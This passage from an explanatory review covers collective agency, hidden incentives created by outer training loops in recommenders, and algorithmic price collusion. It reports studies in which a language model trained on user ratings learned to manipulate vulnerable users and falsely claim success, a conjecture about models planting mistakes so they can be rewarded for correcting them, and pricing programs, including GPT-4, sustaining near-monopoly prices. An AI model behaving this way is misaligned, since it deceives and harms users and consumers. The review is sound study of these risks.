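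On its own, this definition is too broad. If a utility equals 7 whatever happens, every policy achieves the maximum, so anything, including a jammed valve, responds rationally to it. Describing the valve this way is never wrong, but it doesn't help predict what the valve will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it responds differently to the same inputs in at least two contexts. The jammed valve fails this test, while the greenhouse controller passes because it sends "open" under one wiring and "close" under the other. The test excludes only things that never adapt. A part that changed its behaviour haphazardly would still count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility, so an investigator should also check that the proposed utility helps predict the part's behaviour.

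To move from two learners to one agent, they use *causal abstraction*, which specifies when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one. The investigator first writes a kind of dictionary between the models. It matches each variable in the simple model to variables in the detailed one, and it translates interventions as well as values. The simple model is a valid abstraction if two procedures always give the same answer:

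- intervene in the detailed model and translate the result
- translate the intervention and carry it out in the simple model

The answers must agree for every intervention in the dictionary and when nobody intervenes. In a *strong* abstraction, every change to a mechanism in the simple model also corresponds to something an investigator could do in the detailed model. A group is a collective agent if a valid abstraction replaces it with a single agent.

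The proof for actor-critic is short. Jørgensen and colleagues treat a system with two actions and two states, like the greenhouse, but allow chance to play a part. Suppose "open" leaves the greenhouse cool with probability p and "close" leaves it cool with probability q. Let the average reward be c on cool days and h on hot ones. The expected rewards for the two commands are

open: pc + (1 − p)h

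close: qc + (1 − q)h

In the two-learner model, the critic minimises its average squared error by predicting these two numbers, and the actor sends the command with the larger prediction. In the one-agent model, a single player works out the same two numbers from p, q, c and h and sends the command with the larger expected reward. The command is therefore the same in both models for any values of p, q, c and h. The rewiring changes p from 1 to 0 and q from 0 to 1, and the melons swap c and h, and each change has the same effect in both models. If someone overrides the command, temperature and reward also behave identically in the two models, so the one-agent model is a strong abstraction.

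The single player chooses the larger expected reward in every context, so it responds rationally to a utility equal to the reward. Its diagram has one decision, with a path from the command through the temperature to the player's utility. Everitt and colleagues' test therefore detects the incentive that it missed in the more detailed diagram.

The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are right for both commands. Minimising error does not guarantee this, because the critic is scored only on the command the actor sends. After the rewiring, a critic that predicted 1 for "open" and 0 for "close" would make no errors as long as the actor kept sending "open", and the actor would have no reason to switch. A real system needs exploration to escape this situation.

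The one-agent model also cannot predict what happens when someone freezes or corrupts the critic's predictions, because it contains no critic. It describes only where the learners settle, so for the first three days after the rewiring it would predict "close" while the actual system was still sending "open". Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not naturally cover learning itself, or learners that cycle without settling, as the players of matching pennies do.

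Two players can share an objective without acting as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, both receive 2 if they both choose 1, and neither receives anything if their choices differ. When both are choosing 0, a player who switches alone gets nothing, so they can remain there. A single agent controlling both choices would pick 1 for each, so a one-agent model predicts only one of the pair's two stable outcomes. If each player instead expects the other to adapt to its choice, they both choose 1 and the one-agent model becomes valid. When Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to a human and a robot assistant with a shared utility, it mistakenly assigned all the decisions to one agent.

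*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the deeper objection that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. Essentially the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and their procedure detects an agent in only one of the two drawings. Jørgensen and colleagues also begin with diagrams that include mechanisms, so the objection seems to apply to their definition too. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the investigator includes. That choice is fairly obvious for a greenhouse but may not be for thousands of interacting programs.

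### When the parts never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved a result in the other direction, which can rule out a collective agent. Suppose two timers keep a greenhouse cool, one by opening a vent at noon and the other by starting a fan at two. Neither timer changes its schedule when the crop or the wiring changes. The result implies that the timers together cannot be a non-trivial collective agent, however well they cool the greenhouse.

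This holds under three conditions. Every component of the candidate agent must follow a fixed policy, regardless of changes to mechanisms elsewhere. The simple model must be a strong abstraction of the detailed one. And the translation must not merge different values of the inputs on which the candidate agent's decision depends.

Merging different states in a model can make a fixed rule appear to change. For example, a valve might always open above 30 degrees, while a simple model records every temperature above 25 as "warm". Most warm days reach about 27 degrees in spring, so the valve usually stays shut, but most reach 33 in summer, so it usually opens. Someone who sees only the simple model would conclude that the valve's policy for warm days had changed.

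The result requires fixed policies, which makes it hard to apply to learning systems. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could eventually provide assurance about AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate could fail if the debaters colluded. However, debaters that are still in training would not have fixed policies. Even the timers would no longer meet the condition if the grower reset them with each new crop and the investigator counted the grower as part of the system. The result also does not imply that parts that adapt will form a collective agent.

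### Countries as agents in a simulated vote

Whether a group is a collective agent can also be a matter of degree, and Jørgensen and colleagues measured it in a simulation. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, and each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The numbers a, b and d varied from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore gained from some pollution at home but lost from too much of it, and they also lost from the worldwide total.

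The researchers compared three ways of voting. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves vote, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. In a median vote, the country adopts the middle of its citizens' preferred levels. In a random dictator vote, the country picks one citizen at random and adopts that citizen's preferred level.

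They then lowered citizens' appetite for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with a utility of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to predict how changes in citizens' preferences would change the countries' preferences, and tested the predictions on 500 others. The baseline was a forecast that pollution would stay at its pre-intervention level. The errors below are summed across the five countries and averaged over the tests.

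| Voting rule | Error with one agent per country | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first row gives little evidence about collective agency, because the citizens' utilities add up to a formula of the same form as the country model. The model can therefore be exact, and the remaining error of 0.062 comes from imperfect fitting. The low error under median voting is more interesting. The median vote does not add up utilities, so an exact fit is not guaranteed, yet each country still reacted much as a single agent would.

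Under the random dictator, a country follows one randomly drawn citizen, whose utility has exactly the form that the researchers assumed. On any single draw, the country therefore behaves perfectly like an agent. But the next draw may pick someone with different preferences, and the model had to make its predictions without knowing who would be chosen. Its poor result shows that it could not find a stable goal for each country across draws, though a better model might.

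Jørgensen and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept and say that they put simplicity ahead of realism. It shows that an investigator can turn their definition into a measurement, and that the same citizens can look more or less like one agent depending on how they vote. It cannot show that real countries behave like this, because the citizens' preferences all had the same convenient form, the population stayed the same, and the test interventions came from the same distribution as the training ones.

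The researchers also chose the form of each country's utility in advance, so the simulation did not test whether anyone could discover an unexpected goal. They compared its predictions only with a forecast of no change. A neural network trained to predict pollution directly, without assuming that countries have goals, might have done equally well. Beating such a model would be stronger evidence that the countries were acting as agents.

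## Training loops around a recommender: an incentive to change the users

Both learners in an actor-critic pair adjust continually as rewards arrive. Engineers often add a slower process, or *outer loop*, that compares whole learners and keeps, copies or adjusts them according to their results. An outer loop can favour behaviour that the learners' own training discourages. For example, it could favour a recommender (software that chooses which articles or videos to show each user) that changes its users so that they become easier to predict.

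### Easier users instead of better predictions

Suppose a news site trains its recommender only to predict each reader's next click. Half of the clicks come from football fans, who choose the football story 90% of the time. The other half come from readers with broad tastes, who choose even their favourite kind of story only 30% of the time. A recommender that knows these preferences will predict 60% of clicks correctly. If the readers with broad tastes leave, its accuracy rises to 90%, even though it has not become better at predicting any individual reader.

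*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a system causes in the data it later receives. A recommender can cause one by driving away some kinds of user or by changing what the remaining users like. Such a shift can also be welcome, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data because drivers brake and avoid the crashes it predicted.

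The news site's recommender is rewarded in training for guessing the next click correctly. Driving a reader away helps only with later guesses, so the written objective gives the recommender no reason to do it. In the paper's terms, the incentive is *present*, because driving readers away would improve performance, but *hidden* from the learner, which behaves as though it did not exist. A different training method may *reveal* the incentive, meaning that a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Hidden optimisation, unlike a hidden incentive in this sense, does affect behaviour. Krueger and colleagues worried that engineers who did not know about such an incentive might reveal it by accident.

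### A test with a costly action

A learner might fail to pursue an incentive because the problem is too hard. To rule this out, the researchers built a very easy test based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the test, the learner plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
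|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 at each step, while one that always cooperates earns 0.

The learner used REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. The researchers set the learner to count only the immediate reward, so it should learn to defect. Defecting passes the test because a learner that ignores future rewards has no incentive to change its future data. A learner fails if it cooperates more often than it defects.

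In a companion test, the learner has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is always zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Guessing that high adds at least 0.25 to the learner's expected squared error now but makes its next prediction easier.

### Why the outer loop favours the costly action

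The researchers then added *population-based training*, which Jaderberg and colleagues had introduced in 2017. It trains many learners side by side and intervenes after every T steps:

1. It scores each learner, in this test by its reward on the last of the T steps.
2. It replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%.
3. It randomly changes the learners' training settings, such as how large an adjustment they make after each reward.

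The copies include everything that a learner has learned, so the outer loop can select a policy directly.

Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p, and its previous action was to cooperate with probability m. Its average reward is

m − p/2 − 1/2

The learner's own training compares the two actions available now. The previous action is already fixed, so m does not change and cooperating only lowers the reward. The outer loop compares learners, and a learner that cooperates often now probably cooperated at the previous step too. If its policy has barely changed, m is about p and the average reward is about (p − 1)/2, which rises with p. Cooperative learners therefore tend to score better and get copied, even though the outer loop uses only one reward from each learner.

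This reasoning can apply even when T is 1. A learner keeps its policy through the round of copying unless the outer loop replaces it, so its previous action still reflects its current policy. The researchers found cooperation when T was 1 and suggest this correlation between action and policy as a reason. They also give an example in which five learners, with no training of their own, all cooperate until learner 1 switches to defecting. After each step, a copy of the best learner replaces the worst.

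| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |
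| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 (no change) |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | |

Krueger and colleagues work through the first two steps and write that the cycle then repeats. Under their rewards, however, defection dies out. A defector earns 1/2 only once, because its defection then becomes the previous action and lowers its next reward.

The population therefore passes a simple disturbance test, because it restores cooperation after one member defects. But with T = 1 the same rule would also remove a lone cooperator from a population of defectors, because its first cooperation earns −1. If the outer loop waited two steps, that cooperator would reach a reward of 0, the best in the group, and would spread. In the experiments the learners began with random policies, so some cooperated often from the start.

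### Which learners passed

| Set-up | Result | Result with context swapping |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no outer loop | Passed | Passed |
| Population-based training, large population and short intervals | Often failed | Cooperation fell close to the level without an outer loop |
| REINFORCE as the outer loop | Cooperation appeared only when T was above 1 | Cooperation fell |
| Q-learning, ordinary start | Passed | Not reported |
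| Q-learning, special start | Failed in 10 of 30 runs | Passed every run |

The researchers compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which the outer loop can copy. Running the outer loop at short intervals gives it more chances to copy such learners before their own training teaches them to defect. The prediction test showed the same pattern.

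Two further experiments distinguished between possible explanations. One replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was above 1, so optimising reward over more than one step can be enough to reveal the incentive.

The other experiment had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. This learner also ignored future rewards, and 10% of the time it acted at random. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But successive actions are usually the same, so cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection mostly follows defection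 and earns −1/2. A stray defection can earn 1/2 and prompt a switch to defecting, but further defections soon lower the average for defecting.

In the ten failed runs, the averages for defection and cooperation both stayed around −0.07, and the learner cooperated most of the time. In the other runs, it settled on defecting, with averages of about −0.45 for defection and −0.92 for cooperation. Failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. They occurred only with a contrived start, in which the previous action was cooperation and the learner had one invented memory of defecting and earning −1/2. The result shows that a learner can act against its immediate interest without an outer loop, but not that Q-learning often does so.

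### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, starts each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves it to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2 in reward, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. In the formula above, m now depends on another learner's policy, so a learner's average reward falls as its own p rises. The outer loop then favours defectors, as the learners' own training does.

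Swapping greatly reduced cooperation in both tests, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time with a population of 10 and T = 1. The method assumes that the copies do not influence one another and that the same behaviour works well in every copy. The second assumption caused problems when the researchers applied the method to a recommender.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Users of that type then visit more or less often, depending on how much the top article interests them. Their interest in the top article's topic always grows, which the researchers assumed because of evidence that people find repeated claims more believable.

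Twenty recommenders, each with its own copy of the site, learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate ones with copies of the most accurate. The researchers ran 20 trials with the outer loop and compared them with matching trials without it.

With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users changed faster, and so did users' interests, which also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

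More accurate recommenders might shift their users more whatever the outer loop selects for, so the researchers compared recommenders with equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more change than those trained without it, while at low accuracy they caused less. This supports the idea that copying favoured recommenders that shifted their users, but does not prove it, because a recommender can also reach a given accuracy by acquiring users whose choices are easier to predict.

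Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here. As the copies of the site developed different audiences, a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next. Without an outer loop, swapping mainly made learning harder.

The researchers called their model an "extremely crude representation of reality" and programmed the changes in users into it. The experiment therefore shows that an outer loop can increase a shift that already occurs, not that real news sites have this problem. The pattern also depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each user type and on letting the audience change faster than individual users' interests.

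The word "goal" fits this case only loosely. Accuracy was the written objective of both the recommenders and the outer loop, and the system as a whole also optimised for it. Changing the audience was a means to accuracy and was not in any written objective. The researchers detected its role by removing the outer loop. A stronger test would restore the original audience halfway through and check whether the recommenders adapted to change it again.

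### Measuring a shift before release

Later researchers studied how a company could detect such changes before releasing a recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model on records of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had chosen. The model simulated how users' preferences would change under a new recommender.

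To judge whether a change was suspicious, the researchers compared users' new preferences with their initial ones and with those they would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The scores below measure how well the chosen items matched each set of preferences, in a simulation where the researchers knew the users' true preferences.

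| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender engaged users most, but it did so by giving them items that their original selves would not have valued. The recommender trained on all three scores engaged users somewhat less but stayed much closer to both reference points. Its high sum is unsurprising, since it was trained to maximise that sum. It is more informative that the method still worked, with a sum of 15.52, when Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of the simulated users themselves.

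The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less. Hiding an incentive to change users therefore does not prevent the change, which can still occur as a side effect. The 2022 experiment was partly artificial, because the researchers designed the simulated users so that a long-term recommender would gain by changing them. Their method also needs an assumption about how real people choose between items.

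### Training on real and simulated users

A randomised experiment on a short-video platform shows that a brief change in a recommender's data can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign that promoted clips of celebrities urging users to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

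Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting rise to the recommender. They argue that it had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and that the campaign supplied the missing data. Random assignment makes the effect on use convincing, but the evidence for this explanation is less direct, such as what the platform showed users afterwards. Even if the explanation is right, the recommender detected tastes that users already had. The experiment did not test whether an outer loop gave it an incentive to create new ones.

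Language models can learn to influence users more directly than recommenders do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to do something harmful, such as skip essential medication, and rated later replies more highly if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to play down the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

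In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from notes about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration, and they showed no difference for this model.

Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings. But when the model's task was to make bookings with a broken tool, filtering stopped it from falsely claiming success, and it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

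These results are evidence that training on user approval can produce manipulation, at least with simulated users. They are weaker evidence of hidden optimisation, because approval was the model's explicit objective. They also do not show that looking further ahead makes manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behaviour when they trained over as many as ten exchanges instead of one or two, perhaps because training over more exchanges was unstable.

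### Planting mistakes to correct later

A conjecture from 2026 applies the outer-loop argument to the training of language models. It assumes that the person or program judging a model's replies gives a higher score for correcting an earlier mistake than for being right from the start. Training usually rewards only the latest reply, so a model would learn to correct mistakes but would gain nothing by making them. But if models trained on conversations they had written in earlier rounds, and engineers kept the models with the best final scores, a model could score higher by planting simple mistakes early and correcting them later.

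Selecting among many language models in this way would be very expensive, but a similar process might act on styles of reply within one model. Suppose engineers discard the worst replies, train the model on the rest and let it write the next round's practice conversations. A style of making small mistakes and correcting every mistake already in the conversation would at first score lower than a consistently accurate style. But the error-making replies that survived would put more mistakes into the next conversations, creating more chances to score highly by correcting them.

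No experiment on language models supports this conjecture. It requires judges to prefer a corrected answer to one that was right the first time. It also requires the style that makes mistakes to be better at correcting them than the accurate style. Otherwise both styles would benefit equally from the planted mistakes, so planting them would give no advantage. Similarly, cooperation gives a learner no advantage when context swapping passes the benefit to the next learner.

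## Pricing algorithms: high prices without an agreement

Pricing programs can produce an outcome nobody asked for, even without an outer loop like the one around the recommenders. When two sellers use programs that each maximise their own seller's profit and cannot communicate with each other, the sellers often end up charging nearly as much as a monopolist would.

Economists compare such prices with two benchmarks. At the *competitive price*, neither seller could earn more today by changing its own price alone. The *monopoly price* maximises the sellers' combined profit. It is higher because a seller that cuts its price takes some of its new customers from the other seller, which wouldn't benefit someone who owned both.

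Researchers disagree about whether high prices alone amount to collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level. Many economists reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts them.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two firms with similar products that each cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each firm's program could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembered only both firms' prices from the previous period.

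The programs used Q-learning, but unlike the short-sighted learner in the cooperation test, they also valued future rewards. Each program kept a table with an estimate for every price in each of the 225 situations it could remember, or 3,375 estimates in all. An estimate covered the profit from charging that price now plus the profit that would follow, with each later period counting 5% less than the one before. After every period, the program updated the one estimate it had just used. In the main experiment, the rule was

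new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the prices with the highest estimates. In the main experiment, a program still chose prices at random about 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% after a million. A run ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

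They measured the outcome by the *profit gain*, which is 0% if the sellers earn what they would at competitive prices and 100% if they earn what a monopolist would. Across a wide range of learning speeds and amounts of experimentation, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, so each seller earned about 0.32 per period instead of the competitive 0.22. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

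Programs that had no memory, and so could not react to a price cut, charged close to the competitive price. So did programs that ignored future profit. High prices therefore seemed to depend on the sellers' expected responses to each other.

### A forced price cut

Once the programs had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, then let both carry on as before. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller typically responded by cutting its own price by 13%, to about 1.54. The seller that had been forced to cut also charged a low price in that same period. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods.

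Under the demand formula, cutting the price from 1.78 to 1.62 raises a seller's profit from 0.32 to 0.35 for one period. In the next period, both prices are near 1.54 and each seller earns only about 0.25. The cut reduced the seller's total discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, on average by 3–4%.

The pair passes the disturbance test because both sellers respond to the price cut in ways that restore the high prices. Neither program's written objective includes a high price, either its own or its rival's.

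The researchers also paired sellers from different runs and let them keep learning, but without random experiments. The profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, so the sellers' coordination was almost entirely specific to their original partners. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. High prices can thus return after a seller is replaced, as long as both sellers can still learn.

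Maximising combined profit describes the pair's behaviour fairly well when the sellers are identical, but not when one has lower costs. A monopolist who owned both firms would shift sales towards the one with lower costs. In the experiment, the firm with higher costs got a disproportionate share of the extra profit, and when its costs were four times its rival's, the profit gain dropped to 71%. Treating the pair as a single monopolist would therefore lead to a correct prediction of high prices but a wrong one of how the firms divide the market.

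### Whether the price war is a punishment

Calvano and colleagues interpret the price war as a punishment that the sellers have learned to use, partly because after a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them. There would be no obvious explanation for these further cuts if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and then switched off their learning. Forcing one seller to cut its price produced the same price war, and prices recovered in 98% of the pairs. But forcing a seller to raise its price, which gives the other seller nothing to punish, also set off a price war in 960 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same reaction to price rises.

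Once a pair of sellers stops learning, each seller's table gives one fixed price for each situation, so today's two prices determine tomorrow's. There are only 225 possible pairs of prices, so prices must eventually stay constant or settle into a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or cycle, so prices in those markets would return there after any disturbance.

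The researchers then filled the sellers' tables with random numbers. Pairs of these untrained sellers still returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, although they took about 14 periods instead of five and more often ended up at low prices. The disturbance test can therefore mislead, because a system with few possible states may return to where it was without having learned anything. An investigator needs to compare the system with a version whose parts are untrained. For these sellers, the learning stage gives better evidence of steering, because pairs that began by choosing at random nearly always ended up at high prices.

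If the threat of a price war held prices up, no seller should be able to gain by undercutting. As in the original study, a price cut lasting one period was rarely profitable. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated each seller's best long-run plan against its partner's fixed table, and this plan would have raised the seller's profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have done better.

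Calvano and colleagues estimated the average loss from imperfect play at only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute most of the discrepancy to the earlier calculation, which they believe considered a narrower set of departures. This may not explain the discrepancy, because Calvano and colleagues say they compared each seller with its best response. Training also affects the gain available, which averaged 10.4% in five pairs that learned until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study.

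In another test, each seller faced a program that kept its price high until someone undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut the program. They had not learned a general rule about how to treat rivals. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the sellers stop experimenting before they discover a profitable way to undercut each other.

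Customers pay the same high prices under either interpretation, but the dispute matters more for whether the pair of sellers is an agent. With learning off, the sellers follow fixed policies. If the other conditions of Jørgensen and colleagues' result hold, such a pair cannot be a non-trivial collective agent, though a pair that is still learning might be one.

### High prices without threats

Sellers can also keep prices high when one of them never reacts to the other. Suppose two shops sell a downloadable map that costs nothing to produce. Each day, one customer who is willing to pay up to $10 buys from the cheaper shop. Prices move in steps of 50 cents. Competition should push the price close to zero.

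The first shop installs a program that learns which price has earned the most. The second shop's owner tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to charge $5 or $10, whatever the first shop does. The first shop's program can charge $4.50 and always get the customer, or charge $9.50 and get the customer half the time, for an average of $4.75, so it learns to charge $9.50. The second shop then gets the customer on the days it charges $5 and earns $2.50 a day on average. The customer pays an average of $7.25, and both shops earn far more than they would at prices near zero.

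The second shop can't threaten anyone, because its prices depend only on a coin flip. It also isn't obviously making a mistake. It could earn more tomorrow by charging $9, but if it charged $9 every day, the first shop's program would learn to charge $8.50.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues prove a general version of this. The first seller uses any *no-regret* algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. The second seller can use any strategy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. Prices then end up at a constant fraction of the monopoly price, and both sellers benefit. The fraction they can prove is small, but their numerical results suggest that it is at least 0.74.

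The result depends on the first seller committing to its algorithm before the second chooses a strategy. If both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms, prices in the simplest version of the market fall to the competitive level. The theory also assumes that total demand stays fixed up to the maximum price, whereas real customers might stop buying maps as the price rises.

### Speed and choice of algorithm

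A common objection to the Q-learning experiments is that the programs learn too slowly for any firm to wait for them. With typical settings, the programs of Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 periods to settle. If each period lasted five minutes, that would take about eight years. The market would change in that time, and the programs would charge random prices for much of it.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. But programs coordinated badly with new partners until they had learned again, which weakens the second reply. Faster algorithms are a more direct answer. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used actor-critic programs that could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months at five minutes per period. In 36% of his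 simulations, learned punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable. In the others, the gains from such cuts were typically hundredths of a percent.

Q-learning may also not represent what firms use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* points out that most of this research relies on Q-learning, although nobody has shown that it is widespread in actual pricing. The paper also notes that the effect disappears with enough random experimentation. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), programs that learn only from the prices they charge can sustain nearly monopolistic prices, while programs that also work out what other prices would have earned tend to price competitively.

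Even the number of available prices affects the result. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 100 without lengthening the training, the average price fell from 64% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 24%. Calvano and colleagues made the same change but trained their sellers until they were stable, and still found a profit gain of 70%. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) also reports high prices, along with apparent punishments, among sellers that use neural networks. High prices are therefore not limited to Q-learning, but a pricing program will not necessarily produce them.

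### Petrol stations in Germany

Field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which have to report their prices publicly. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins (the price of fuel minus its cost).

They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers, list four signs:

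- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this condition, most of them in the summer of 2017, which fits the date the software arrived.

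Stations that expected higher margins for other reasons might have been more likely to buy the software. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether headquarters was encouraging adoption. They then estimated how adoption prompted by this encouragement affected margins. This method works only if headquarters did not raise margins in some other way at the same time.

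Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but did not raise them at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, and did not rise otherwise. (In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and her co-authors reported a 28% rise in two-station markets where both adopted, and no change where only one did.) If margins had risen only because the software was better at predicting demand, a lone adopter should have gained too. This suggests that the increase came from how the stations' programs interacted.

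Where every station adopted algorithmic pricing, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This looks more like punishment for undercutting than the behaviour of the simulated Q-learning sellers did, because those sellers started a price war after either a cut or a rise. But a station that only wanted to avoid losing customers would also respond this way.

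Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company. They could not observe whether competing stations used the same software. If the stations did, their shared supplier might have coordinated prices, in which case the higher margins did not emerge from independent programs. Nobody forced a station to cut its price either, so the field evidence shows that margins rose but not that they would recover after such a cut.

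### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need long training in a particular market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4 set each firm's prices in a market like the one that Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, the model received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price.

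The researchers instructed the model to make long-run profit its top priority. They did not mention coordination or retaliation, or tell the model that its competitor was also a program. They compared two endings to the opening instructions. Both told the model to explore many pricing strategies. One added that the model should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more.

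Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions, in 21 runs of each. They were substantially higher under the version that repeated the importance of profit, where total profits came close to a monopolist's. Neither prompt would give a regulator an obvious reason for suspicion. Missing information did not cause the difference, because models given the first prompt answered, when asked, that lower prices usually bring more sales.

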